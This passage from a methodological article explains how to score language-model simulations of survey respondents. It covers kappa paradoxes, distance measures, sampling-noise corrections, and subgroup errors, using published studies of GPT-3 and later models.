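In the example, Pe is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50. With Po as the observed agreement,

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe) = (0.59 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.18

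A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than shuffled votes, and a negative value means worse.

For the tetrachoric correlation, software assumes that the hidden leanings behind the real and simulated votes together follow a two-dimensional bell curve, and searches for the correlation that would produce the four counts. If both sets of votes split evenly, there is an exact formula, where s is the share of pairs in which both votes are Republican:

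r = sin(2π × (s − 0.25)) = sin(2π × (0.295 − 0.25)) = 0.28

The tetrachoric correlation, 0.28, is higher than kappa because reducing each leaning to one of two votes conceals part of the relationship between them. A common shortcut uses only the odds ratio (OR), here (59 × 59) / (41 × 41) = 2.07. It estimates the correlation as (OR^(π/4) − 1) / (OR^(π/4) + 1), which also gives 0.28. The shortcut can fail when one cell holds most of the cases. In a mailing-list message, *Tetrachoric correlation in R vs. stata*, Dalgaard (2006) discussed a table with 522 of 632 cases in one cell and called the shortcut's estimate of 0.62 far off the mark.

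The intraclass correlation compares how much people differ from one another with how much each person's real and simulated votes differ. Argyle and colleagues used a version that describes the average of the two votes, calculated it in three ways and reported the lowest result. When the real and simulated votes have the same overall split, this version is close to 2 × kappa / (1 + kappa), so it adds little to kappa but looks more favorable. For the whole 2012 sample, kappa was 0.69 and the intraclass correlation was 0.81.

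### One-sided groups and divided groups

Rearranging the kappa formula recovers the chance agreement from the two published figures:

Pe = (Po − kappa) / (1 − kappa)

The last column of this table applies the formula to the 2012 results.

| Group, 2012 | Proportion agreement | Kappa | Intraclass correlation | Implied chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong partisans | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 | about 0.57 |
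| Black respondents | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| Liberals | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Leaners | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Weak partisans | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Pure independents | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.51 |

The figure for strong partisans is rough, because rounding in the published numbers allows anything from 0.46 to 0.67.

A chance agreement of 0.96 means that about 98 percent of both the real and the simulated votes of Black respondents went to Obama. Labeling every vote "Democratic" would have matched about 98 percent of the real votes, with a kappa of exactly 0. GPT-3 clearly captured how the group votes but was not much use for finding the few Black respondents who chose Romney. Pure independents score low on both raw agreement and kappa for a different reason. Their chance agreement is only 0.51, and GPT-3's raw agreement was just 8 points higher.

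The 2016 results show that kappa is not very informative without the agreement figure. Liberals had an agreement of 0.95 and pure independents 0.62, yet both groups had a kappa of 0.25 and an intraclass correlation of 0.39.

Medical statisticians use kappa to compare two doctors' diagnoses, and they call high agreement with low kappa a paradox. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) compared two tables that both had an agreement of 0.85. Kappa was 0.70 in the table where the two answers were about equally common, and 0.32 in the table where one answer made up 85 to 90 percent. In the simulations of *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the effect became evident once one answer exceeded about 60 percent. Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend replacing kappa with the B-statistic, which was 0.72 for the balanced table and 0.82 for the one-sided table. For simulated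 surveys, this would discard useful information, because a low kappa in a one-sided group correctly indicates that the simulation cannot pick out the members who differ from the majority.

Kappa has another quirk that is more troubling here. When two simulations match equally many people, the one with the wrong majority gets the higher kappa. Two of Shankar and Bangdiwala's tables have an agreement of 0.60, and in both, one set of answers splits 60 to 40. Kappa is 0.17 in the table where the other set also splits 60 to 40, and 0.23 in the table where it splits 40 to 60, because two sets with opposite majorities match less often by chance.

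Huang and Lee found a related effect with current models. Their score for individual agreement, a weighted kappa, rose in 23 of 24 comparisons between prompts, but in 8 of those 23 the average squared error rose too. This happened because the simulated answers became more spread out, which raised the error expected by chance by more than the actual error. They did not test whether the increases in squared error were statistically significant.

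### Groups with almost no variation

Argyle and colleagues warn that correlations and kappa do not work well when more than 95 percent of the pairs of real and simulated votes fall into one cell of the table. Both were quite low for strong Democrats alone, although the real and simulated votes were nearly identical, so they also reported plain agreement.

Suppose that 99 of 100 strong Democrats vote for the Democrat and one for the Republican, and that the simulation also produces one Republican vote but assigns it to the wrong person. Agreement is then 0.98 and kappa is −0.01. Assigning that vote to the right person would raise both to 1. The tetrachoric correlation is no more stable than kappa. According to R Documentation's *tetrachoric {psych}*, the function that Argyle and colleagues used replaces an empty cell with 0.5, so the estimate for such a group depends partly on a value that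 is not in the data.

Suppose the group also includes 100 strong Republicans who mirror the strong Democrats, with one misplaced vote on each side. Agreement for the 200 people is still 0.98, but chance agreement falls to 0.50, kappa rises to 0.96 and the tetrachoric correlation is almost exactly 1. The simulation is no better at distinguishing between people within either party. The combined figures are high because the two parties vote in opposite ways and the simulation knows each person's party.

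The same effect raises the whole-sample correlation, which was 0.90 in 2012. The correlation was 0.84 for conservatives, 0.81 for liberals, and lower still for weak partisans, moderates and pure independents. Each of these groups covers only part of the range of opinion, which leaves less variation for a simulation to reproduce. Men, women and all four age groups include strong supporters of both parties, and their correlations were all 0.90 or 0.91. A high correlation for women is therefore weak evidence that a simulation reproduces women without a party accurately.

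### Why a faithful simulation can score worse

Drawing votes at random in the true proportions reproduces a group's split, but it matches fewer individuals than always naming the majority candidate. In a group that votes 55 to 45, with nothing in the persona prompt to distinguish its members, the random draws match the real voter

0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.505

of the time, compared with 0.55 for the majority rule. Correcting for chance does not fix this, because the expected kappa is 0 for both.

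Better information about the members does not remove the problem. If the simulator can tell apart the two halves from the earlier example, which vote 80 and 30 percent Republican, the most faithful simulation draws votes in those proportions within each half. This gives an agreement of 0.63 and a kappa of 0.25, while naming each half's majority gives 0.75 and 0.50. GPT-3's 2016 scores for pure independents were almost the same as the faithful simulation's, at 0.62 and 0.25. Scores this low are therefore compatible with a perfect simulation, although GPT-3's was not faithful, since its votes came from a cutoff and not from random draws.

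Wang, Chen and Wen (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation*, analysed the usual test, which checks whether the model's most probable answer matches the person's. They proved that a model with exactly the right probabilities gets the same score as one that puts all its probability on the most common answer. If the person gave a less common answer, a model that puts all its probability on that answer scores higher than the one with the right probabilities. Such reversals should average out over many people with the same description, but the ties remain. To compare whole distributions, the researchers had 193 people spread probability over the possible answers to each of 100 questions.

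Ordinary surveys record only one answer per person, but researchers can still evaluate a model's probabilities with a proper scoring rule, which gives the best average score when those probabilities are true. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) uses two such rules, log-loss and the Brier score, and lower is better for both. Log-loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual answer. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the actual result, which is 1 for the answer the person gave and 0 for every other answer. In the 55 to 45 group, a model that gives a probability of 0.55 to the majority answer averages a log-loss of 0.69 and a Brier score of 0.50. A model that gives it 0.95 averages 1.38 and 0.82.

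Chen and colleagues found that a model's answers can move much closer to the real distribution with almost no change in individual accuracy. On ten General Social Survey questions, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 matched 58.7 percent of individual answers when it had to pick one option and 58.3 percent when it stated a probability for each. Between the two formats, its average distance from the real distributions fell from 0.090 to 0.011 on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence that runs from 0 to 1. For comparison, a lookup table that returned the most common answer among real people with the same traits scored 58.9 percent on accuracy.

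Conventional statistical models also face a trade-off between predicting individuals and reproducing the spread of their answers. D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, predicted attitudes to AI among 10,935 working-age Europeans. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, predicted individuals best, with a correlation of 0.52 between its predictions and the real scores, but the standard deviation of its predictions was only 48 percent of the real one. The best prediction for a person is the average for similar people, which leaves out the differences among them. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini had a correlation of 0.38 and kept 85 percent of the spread. More spread is not always better, since Grok 4.1 Fast had 133 percent of the real spread and too low an average.

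### What the cut at one half does

Argyle and colleagues converted GPT-3's probabilities into predicted votes using a cutoff of 0.50. The cutoff hardly matters for strong partisans if their probabilities are close to 0 or 1, but in a group whose probabilities cluster around 0.50, a small error can change many predicted votes.

Suppose a group's simulated probabilities of voting Republican follow a bell curve with an average of 0.47 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Only 27 percent of them are above the 0.50 cut, so the simulated group votes 27 percent Republican instead of 47. Raising every probability by 6 points, the size of GPT-3's overall error in Trump's favor in 2020, increases that share to 73 percent. In a group with an average of 0.90 and the same spread, this shift would change almost no votes.

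The 2012 results hint at such a distortion among pure independents. With a kappa of 0.16, their intraclass correlation should have been about 0.28, but it was 0.22. The lowest of the three versions of this correlation falls below the expected value when the real and simulated splits differ. Working back from the rounded figures gives a difference of roughly 20 points between the real and simulated Republican shares. The cut that turned GPT-3's probabilities into votes may have caused this difference, or the probabilities may already have been inaccurate. The cut is unlikely to explain all of the poor match, because Argyle and colleagues report that using the raw probabilities instead of the votes did not meaningfully change the intraclass correlations.

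Later studies often ask the model the same question several times and keep the most common answer, which has a similar effect. This made little difference for Huang and Lee, who kept the most common of ten answers. The variance of GPT-5.4-mini's answers was about a quarter of the real variance on both of their questions. Using one randomly chosen answer per person gave 27 percent of the real variance, so the model itself gave too narrow a range of answers.

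### Comparing distributions

A researcher who only wants the group's percentages can compare the real and simulated percentages without matching individuals. Mean absolute error is the average gap between them, and total variation distance is half the sum of those gaps. KL divergence depends on the ratios between the two.

The Wasserstein distance takes the order of the options into account. It is the average number of steps that simulated answers would have to move along the scale to match the real ones. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) calculates it from cumulative shares, where F(k) is the share of people who chose option k or any option before it:

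W = Σ |F_real(k) − F_simulated(k)|, summed over every option except the last

The following invented simulations are of a polarised group answering a question with four ordered options, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree".

| Sample | Shares of the four options | Mean absolute error | Total variation | KL divergence | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real group | 40, 10, 10, 40 | n/a | n/a | n/a | n/a |
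| Too moderate | 30, 20, 20, 30 | 10 points | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Too much agreement | 60, 10, 10, 20 | 10 points | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Middle options missing | 50, 0, 0, 50 | 10 points | 0.20 | infinite | 0.20 |

Mean absolute error and total variation are the same for all three simulations, although only one of them produces a majority that the real group doesn't have. Neither measure accounts for the size of a gap relative to the real share. Simulating 45 percent when the real share is 50 is a 5-point error, and so is simulating 1 percent when the real share is 6. KL divergence is about twelve times larger in the second case, where the simulation misses most of a small minority.

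That sensitivity can also be a drawback. KL divergence becomes infinite if no simulated person chose an option that even one real person chose, which can easily happen by chance when the simulated sample is small. It also changes when the real and simulated distributions are swapped, and it does not depend on the order of the options.

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) uses the Wasserstein distance because most survey options have an order. It numbers the options 1, 2, 3 and so on, leaving out refusals. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the steps between options may not be equal.

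Neutral options are a particular problem for divided groups. If half of a group favors a policy and half opposes it, the Wasserstein distance is 1 whether the simulation makes everyone neutral or makes everyone in favor. Total variation is 1 for the neutral simulation and 0.5 for the one-sided one. "Neither agree nor disagree" also may not lie halfway between the two sides. Huang and Lee cite an earlier survey study in which most people who chose it turned out to have no opinion.

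A small distance can also hide a wrong favorite, the error that matters most to a decision-maker. In *RADIUS*, Łajewska, Davidson and colleagues (2026) give an example in which real people preferred one statement to another by 53 to 46 percent and simulated people preferred the other by 54 to 45, yet the total variation distance was only 0.08. In another example, the simulation ranked all three answers correctly but gave the most popular one 98 percent instead of 58. They therefore report the ranking of answers separately from the distance.

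How well simulated answers appear to match human ones can depend on the distance measure. In a test of simulated security experts, *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) found high alignment with human answers on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but much lower alignment for most models on a chi-square score.

### Whether the simulated people resemble real ones

All these distances take one question at a time, so they cannot show whether a simulated person's answers fit together. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, described each person by up to 100 answers from the 2024 ANES or the World Values Survey. They measured the distance from each real person to the most similar simulated person, and compared the 95th percentile of these distances with the same percentile among real people. They call the ratio the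 respondent coverage gap. It is about 1 if the simulated sample is as close to the real people as another real sample would be.

On the ANES, the six language models had ratios between 1.28 and 1.37. A simple generator that drew each answer separately from the real percentages had a ratio of 1.25, although its simulated people combined answers at random. After Kumagae and Kaneko adjusted the models' answers to match the real distribution on every question, the ratios were still between 1.18 and 1.23. A generator that also copied the correlations between pairs of questions reached 1.09. The comparison favors the generators because the researchers built and tested them on the same people's answers.

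Another property is whether a simulation makes group membership matter too much. Chen and colleagues measure this with eta-squared, the share of the variation in answers that lies between groups rather than within them. They calculate it for real and simulated people and subtract the real value from the simulated one. A positive difference means the group label is too predictive in the simulation.

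D'Ecclesiis and colleagues argue against combining such measures into a single score, because the weights would be arbitrary and the total could hide a serious failure on one measure. They choose measures based on how the simulated data will be used. The table below applies this approach to simulated groups.

| What the researcher wants to know | Statistic | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the simulated answer equal the real person's? | Proportion agreement | High in any one-sided group; lower for faithful random draws than for always naming the majority |
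| Can the simulation tell the group's members apart? | Cohen's kappa, intraclass correlation | Unstable when nearly everyone answers alike; kappa can rise when the simulated split is wrong |
| How closely are the real and simulated leanings related? | Tetrachoric correlation | Rises when a group includes opposed camps; unstable when nearly everyone answers alike |
| Are the probabilities for individuals right? | Log-loss, Brier score | Requires stated probabilities and a simple baseline for comparison |
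| By how many points are the group's shares wrong? | Mean absolute error, total variation distance | Same value for near and distant options |
| Has the simulation lost a small minority's answer? | KL divergence | Infinite if an option is empty |
| How far along the scale are the answers misplaced? | Wasserstein distance | Assumes equal steps and a meaningful middle |
| Which answer is the most popular? | Ranking of the options | Leaves out the size of the majority |
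| Are opinions as varied as in the real group? | Ratio of standard deviations | Can be close to 1 when the average is wrong |
| Does the group label matter as much as in reality? | Difference in eta-squared | Treats answer codes as numbers |
| Do the simulated people resemble real ones? | Respondent coverage gap | Requires many answers from each person |

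## How much of a small group's error is sampling noise?

When a simulated group disagrees with a survey, part of the gap can come from the survey's sampling error. Another sample of the same number of pure independents would have given a somewhat different figure. In a small group, this error can be as large as the model error that researchers want to measure.

### How the survey's own error enters the comparison

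Suppose a true share t of a group would choose a certain answer, and m members of the group take the survey. The share who choose that answer in the survey, s, varies from sample to sample with a variance of t(1 − t)/m. Adding this up over all the answer options gives the expected squared sampling error:

V/m, where V = Σ t(1 − t)

V is 0.50 for a yes/no question that splits a group evenly and 0.18 for one that splits it 90 to 10, so a survey measures a divided group less precisely than a group of the same size that mostly agrees.

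Now let c be the share that the model predicts. Its gap from the survey is c − s, which equals (c − t) − (s − t), the model's error minus the survey's error. Squaring this produces a cross term, but the cross term averages out to zero because the survey is as likely to come out too high as too low, whatever the model predicted. That leaves

average of Σ (c − s)² = Σ (c − t)² + V/m

A model's observed squared error is therefore, on average, its true squared error plus V/m. Even a perfect model would appear to make errors, and these would be larger for smaller groups.

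For example, suppose a model's typical error (the root of its average squared error) is 7 points for a group of 100 people and 5 points for a group of 1,000, on questions that split both groups evenly. Sampling accounts for 25 of the 49 squared points of error in the small group, but only 2.5 of the 25 in the large one. Subtracting the sampling error leaves 24 and 22.5, or typical errors of 4.9 and 4.7 points. The model is about equally accurate for both groups, although its raw error is 2 points larger for the small one.

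Bang and colleagues apply this correction to subgroup results from a weekly US poll, which interviews only about 170 Black and 200 Hispanic respondents each time. The correction is smaller if the researcher has shown the model the poll's overall result, because the group's own members contributed to that result and the prediction already contains some of the same chance error. Bang and colleagues then subtract (1 − 2π)V/m, where π is the group's share of the whole sample. For a group that makes up a tenth of the sample, this is 80 percent of the usual amount.

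The correction is valid only as an average over many questions. On a single question, the survey result may happen to be close to the model's prediction, and subtracting V/m can then give a negative squared error. The correction also does not remove errors that a larger sample would not fix, such as the bias from a pollster tending to reach unusually engaged people.

Morris and colleagues use a "sampling floor" for the same purpose. They repeatedly drew 1,000 people from their real survey data and measured how far each draw's percentages were from those in the full data. On presidential approval and the vote for Congress, the simulation's error was close to this floor. They calculated the floor for overall results, and it would be about three times higher for a group of 100. At that size, a perfect simulation would miss by 4 points on average on an evenly split question.

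### Margins and design effects

In a poll of 1,000 people, about 100 will be pure independents. If they split evenly on a question, the 95 percent margin of error for the group is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.098

or about ±10 points, compared with ±3 for the whole poll.

That calculation assumes a simple random sample, which few polls use. Pollsters give more weight to people from groups that respond less, so a few respondents can have a large influence on the result. The design effect measures the resulting increase in variance, as the ratio of the actual variance to that of a simple random sample of the same size. If half the respondents count three times as much as the other half, the design effect is 1.25. Dividing the number of respondents by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With a design effect of 1.5, the 100 independents are equivalent to a simple random sample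 of 67, and the margin of error grows to ±12 points.

Assuming a larger design effect makes a model look better after the correction, because more of the observed error is attributed to the poll. Bang and colleagues measure a model's worth in respondents, which is the number of randomly chosen real people whose average answers would be as accurate as the model's prediction. For the strongest model they tested, the subgroup score rose from 163 to 178 with an assumed design effect of 1.5, and to 196 with a design effect of 2.

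### How firm are the results for pure independents?

The agreement scores in *Out of One, Many* compare individual votes, so V/m does not apply to them directly. They still have a margin of error, because each score is a share of a limited number of people. Calculating that margin requires an estimate of how many pure independents each score is based on.

Reilly and Hunting (2023), in *The fluid voter*, count 4,355 ANES respondents who voted in 2012, 3,124 in 2016 and 3,581 in 2020. Pure independents made up about 9 percent of voters in each election, according to Brookings' *Party-Line Voting in Presidential and Congressional Elections, 1956* (2024). The vote study left out votes for minor candidates, which removes 22 percent of the pure independents who voted in 2016 and 7 percent in 2020, by YouGov's figures, and perhaps 5 percent in 2012.

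| Election | Estimated pure independents with a two-party vote | Agreement | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 370 | 0.59 | 0.54 to 0.64 |
| 2016 | 220 | 0.62 | 0.56 to 0.68 |
| 2020 | 300 | 0.53 | 0.47 to 0.59 |

The 2020 estimate could be too low. Reilly and Hunting's count starts from 5,441 people, but the full pre-election sample of the ANES that year had 8,280, including some it had also interviewed in 2016. The full sample would include perhaps 450 pure independents, which would narrow the interval to 0.48 to 0.58. A design effect of 1.5 would widen all the intervals by a little over a fifth.

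The gap between pure independents and other groups is too large to be sampling noise. Even in 2016, when it was smallest, the next-worst group scored 12 points higher, which is about three standard errors if that group had at least 500 voters. GPT-3 did better than a coin flip on pure independents by more than three standard errors in both 2012 and 2016, but not detectably better in 2020.

The differences between years are less certain. The 3-point rise from 2012 to 2016 could easily be chance. The 9-point fall from 2016 to 2020 is about 2.1 standard errors, or 1.7 with a design effect of 1.5, and it stands out partly because it is the largest of the three differences between years. Cohen's kappa gives somewhat stronger evidence of a decline. It fell from 0.25 to 0.02, roughly 2.6 standard errors, so GPT-3 probably did worse on an election held after its training data ended.

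Sampling noise may also explain why GPT-3 did worse in both 2016 and 2020 than a rule that always predicts the candidate most pure independents chose. In 2020 the rule would have scored 0.58, which is inside GPT-3's interval. In 2016 it would have scored 0.69, which is just outside the interval but inside it if the interval is widened for a design effect of 1.5.

Sampling error explains much less of Sun and colleagues' results on policy questions. Their sample of roughly 650 independents has a margin of error of about ±4 points. On health insurance spending, the real and simulated shares giving the most common simulated answer differed by 2 points, but on each of the other nine questions they differed by at least 20.

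### Significance tests reward small groups

Researchers often use a chi-square test to decide whether a simulated group matches the real one. The test compares the two sets of counts and gives the probability of a difference at least this large if both came from the same distribution. For a given gap in percentages, the statistic grows in proportion to the number of people.

Suppose 50 percent of a real group and 55 percent of its simulated counterpart answer yes. With 200 people on each side, chi-square is 1.0, well below the cutoff of 3.84 for a yes/no question, so the difference is not significant. With 2,000 on each side, the same 5-point gap gives a chi-square of 10, far above the cutoff. A researcher who counts non-significant results as matches would say the simulation reproduced the small group but not the large one.

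On the question about the state of the economy, Sun and colleagues report almost the same KL divergence for Hispanic respondents (0.50) and women (0.51), but a chi-square of 37 for Hispanic respondents and 684 for women. For the same divergence, chi-square grows with sample size. The published percentages correspond to only 115 Hispanic respondents, while women were about half of the sample of 5,441.

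Both of those differences were large enough to be significant, but smaller ones can go undetected. For the presidential vote, Sun and colleagues list eight of their 23 groups in which the simulated respondents differed significantly from the real ones. (They give the p-values as above 0.05, evidently a slip for below.) The list includes men and women but not Native or Hispanic Americans. There were about 200 Native American respondents, and not all of them voted, so the test could miss a gap of 10 points. Native Americans' absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that GPT-3.5 simulated them well.

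Counting matches can also make a simulation look worse than it is. At the usual 5 percent threshold, even a perfect simulation would fail about one test in twenty, so one failure among 23 groups is expected. Reporting each group's gap with its margin of error avoids both problems, because readers can see whether a small group matched closely or the survey had too few people to tell.

Measuring opinion in an evenly split group to within ±3 points takes about 1,070 real respondents from that group. Pure independents are a tenth of the population, so reaching that many requires a poll of nearly 11,000 people, or 16,000 with a design effect of 1.5.

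### Why 200 simulated people is not a general minimum

The size of the simulated sample also matters, but its effect is different. Sun and colleagues shrank their simulated sample in steps from 5,441 people to 1 percent of that size. The results began to drift from the real ones at 163 people. At 108, the simulation put Trump ahead by 51.6 to 48.4 percent, whereas the full simulations had given Biden 57.4 percent on average. They concluded that at least 200 simulated respondents may be necessary, and advised researchers to start there and find the right number by experiment.

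The flip is roughly what chance would produce. A Biden share of 48.42 percent corresponds to 46 votes out of 95, so 13 or so of the 108 simulated people apparently gave no usable answer. If the model's underlying Biden share is 57.4 percent, the standard error with 95 votes is

√(0.574 × 0.426 / 95) = 0.051

The flipped result, from the sample of 108 people, is 9.0 points below the full simulated share, or about 1.8 standard errors. A sample of that size would put Trump ahead about 7 percent of the time, and the chance that at least one of the three smallest samples would do so was about one in five. The flip therefore reflects sampling noise rather than a change in the model's behavior.

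Sun and colleagues support the figure of 200 with a rule of thumb from social science, but the works they cite for it concern factor analysis and related models, not percentages. The number needed depends on how close the result is. With 200 simulated votes, the margin of error is about ±7 points, enough to show a lead like 57 to 43. A simulated 52 to 48 split needs about 2,400 votes to be about two standard errors from a tie.

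These calculations only describe how well a simulated sample represents the model's own average. A researcher can easily remove that part of the error by simulating more people or by averaging the model's probabilities instead of drawing votes. Over ten full runs, the simulated Biden share had a standard deviation of 0.46 points. The real share came from about 3,500 voters, so it had a standard error of about 0.8 points, which more simulation can't reduce.

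Differences between small simulated runs can still mislead someone comparing prompts. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* notes that each of its runs draws new profiles, so part of the difference between prompts comes from the draw. It uses one run per condition, but with all 5,441 simulated people, which keeps that part small.

### What 5,000 simulated people add

When Morris and colleagues increased the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000, the overall error fell by only 0.1 points, to 6.7. The error for subgroups also changed little, staying near 11 points for party groups, 7.5 for race, and 7.2 for age and education. Increasing the number beyond 1,000 to 1,500 made no difference.

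The reason is that the two parts of the error behave differently. With n simulated people drawn at random,

average squared error = (model's error)² + (sampling variance) / n

and only the second part shrinks as n grows. On an evenly split question, 500 random yes/no answers have a standard error of 2.2 points. Combined with a fixed error of 6.7 points, this makes a total of 7.1, so even removing all of the sampling noise would gain less than half a point. The gain in the Verasight test was smaller still, probably because each simulated person gave a probability for every answer, which is less noisy than a single pick.

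The usual formula still gives a margin of error of ±1.4 points for 5,000 simulated respondents, about a fifth of the simulation's average error. This margin measures how much the result would change if the researcher ran the same model again, but readers of polls will mistake it for how far the result is from public opinion.

The formula is even more misleading for groups that a model makes too uniform, because a nearly unanimous sample has little variance. In Sun and colleagues' simulation, 93 percent of independents wanted no change to gun rules, compared with 45 percent of real independents. With 650 people, the simulated group's margin of error is ±2 points, half that of the real group.

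## How can the overall result be right when the subgroups are wrong?

Large errors within groups can leave the overall result almost untouched, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose that group g makes up a share w of the population, that t percent of its real members vote Republican, and that s percent of its simulated members do. The overall result is the average of the group results, with each group counting in proportion to w, so

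overall error = Σ w · (s − t), summed over all groups

This assumes that the simulated sample contains the groups in the right proportions. If group g has share v instead of w, the overall error has another term, Σ (v − w) · s, which can offset the first or add to it.

The following invented electorate has three simulations, all wrong about its groups.

| Group | Share of voters | Real Republican vote | Partisans too loyal | Partisans too moderate | Persona ignored |
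|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 40% | 8% | 1% | 20% | 48.8% |
| Republicans | 40% | 90% | 99% | 78% | 48.8% |
| Independents | 20% | 48% | 44% | 48% | 48.8% |
| Everyone | 100% | 48.8% | 48.8% | 48.8% | 48.8% |

In the simulation with overly loyal partisans, the estimates for the three groups are off by −7, +9 and −4 points. Multiplied by the groups' shares of voters, these errors become −2.8, +3.6 and −0.8, which add up to zero, even though the average voter's group is off by 7.2 points. Errors like these can easily cancel because the two parties are about the same size and vote in opposite ways, so a model that makes all partisans too loyal, or not loyal enough, pushes the total in both directions.

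The total can be close even when a small group is far off and no other errors offset it. In the earlier example, a group that made up a tenth of the population moved the total by only 2 points. If a researcher knows only that the total is within 3 points, a group of that size could be off by 30 points even if every other group were exactly right. Pure independents were 7 percent of the population in 2024, according to the ANES, so their error could be as large as 43 points.

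### Good totals from published simulations

In the 2020 vote simulated by Sun and colleagues, the average KL divergence for the overall result was only 0.0004, although simulated Democrats and Republicans voted almost unanimously for their parties' candidates. With such bloc voting, the total mostly reflects the party shares that the researchers copied from the ANES. Personas with randomly combined traits, though less faithful to real individuals, gave Biden 57.4 percent, closer to his real 58.9 percent than the 55.6 percent from personas built from complete individual records.

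*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) simulated every eligible ANES voter in 2012, 2016 and 2020, five times each. Claude's overall error never exceeded 3.1 points, but its errors for large groups reached 10.8. If a group containing half the voters were off by 10.8 points, it would move the total by 5.4, so an error in the opposite direction would have to offset part of it to keep the overall error within 3.1. Verasight's first test of simulated samples came within four points overall, but Morris and Leff (2026), in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, recall that it had many subgroup errors.

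The overall result can also match when the persona has little effect on the model's answers. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* points out that if a model ignored the persona, a match with the overall result would be no evidence of subgroup accuracy. The researchers therefore removed traits from the personas and measured how far GPT-4.1-mini's overall answers were from the real ones. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.090 with all eight traits, 0.098 without ideology, and 0.186 without ideology and party. Those were the only two traits for which the model reproduced much of the real differences between groups.

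### Do answers at different levels add up?

In a real survey, the result for women always equals the weighted average of the results for Black women, White women and so on, because the same people provide both. A language model's results need not match in this way when a researcher asks about each group separately.

In *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, Li, Li and Qiu (2025) call this property structural consistency. They took the 395 combinations of sex, race, education and religion that occur among 2020 ANES respondents. They asked GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1 the abortion and immigration questions described earlier at five levels of detail: with no persona, with sex alone, and then with race, education and religion added in turn. They used the models' probabilities for each answer, so there was no sampling noise. They then averaged the detailed results, weighted by the ANES population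 figures, and compared the averages with the answers for broader groups.

When personas had up to three traits, the most common answer from GPT-4 and the largest Llama was that a woman should always be able to choose an abortion. When the persona also included religion, their most common answer was that the law should permit abortion only after rape or incest, or when the woman's life is in danger. Half of the real respondents chose the first answer and 23 percent chose the second. A researcher could therefore get the most common answer nationally right with a shorter persona and wrong with a longer one. The models probably treated religious affiliation as determining a person's view on abortion, although 57 percent of the respondents were Protestant or Catholic.

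Li and colleagues also calculated how often a simulated answer would match that of a randomly chosen real member of the group. For women, GPT-4 scored about 0.5 when the persona mentioned only sex, and about 0.35 when the researchers combined results from four-trait personas. If the simulation were faithful, this figure would stay level or rise as the personas became more detailed.

The levels agreed better on immigration because the models' answers barely varied. In nearly all 395 combinations, GPT-4 and the two larger Llamas put more than 95 percent of the probability on a single option. Only about 30 percent of the combinations in the ANES were that uniform, and even this figure is too high, because the average combination contains just 16 respondents and a group of one is always unanimous. As Li and colleagues warn, answers that barely vary will agree across levels whether or not they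 are true. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, although failing it proves that at least one level is wrong. The study also covers only two questions and leaves out party, the trait on which models rely most.

### Could the "average" opinion be an average?

In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026) use similar arithmetic for a check that researchers can run before they collect any human answers. They had nine models each rate, as a man, as a woman and as an average person, how much a claim could harm specific groups on a six-point scale. Such ratings help fact-checkers decide what to check first.

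For each claim, they solved this equation for q, the implied share of men:

average rating = q · (men's rating) + (1 − q) · (women's rating)

If q is below 0 or above 1, no mixture of the simulated men and women could have produced the "average" opinion. The weak test requires q to lie between 0 and 1 for at least a set proportion of the claims on a topic. The strong test requires a single value of q to fit all the claims on the topic, allowing for random variation.

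Suppose the simulated men rate one claim 2 and the women rate it 4, while the simulated average person rates it 3.5. That implies a population that is 25 percent men. On a second claim the ratings are 3, 5 and 3.5, which implies 75 percent men. Both claims pass the weak test, but no single population could produce both averages.

Neumann and colleagues report results for 96 combinations of six models, four ways of asking for the average, and four divisive topics (abortion, Black Americans, illegal immigration and LGBTQ issues). Only 12 combinations passed the weak test when 80 percent of claims had to fit, and 2 passed at 90 percent. Nineteen had a plausible fixed q. On claims about illegal immigration, Llama 3's "average person" fitted a population of at least 95 percent men. Mistral Large passed the weak test on claims about Black Americans, for some prompts even when every claim had to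 fit, but it had no stable q on any topic.

A model that hardly distinguishes men from women is likely to fail the weak test. If all three prompts have the same underlying average, the "average" rating falls between the other two by chance only about a third of the time. Some failures may therefore reflect missing group differences rather than an incoherent average. This would also explain why more combinations passed the strong test than the weak test at 80 percent, even though the strong test is stricter in principle.

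A second check compares simulated group differences with what a knowledgeable person would expect. Men and women should agree that a circle is round and disagree, on average, about claims on abortion. No model met both expectations, though GPT-4.1 came close, with a gap of just 0.12 points between simulated men and women on the obvious claims. But compared with about 1,600 human ratings, GPT-4.1 understated the gap between women and men on abortion by 1.3 points, and GPT-5-mini by 1.9.

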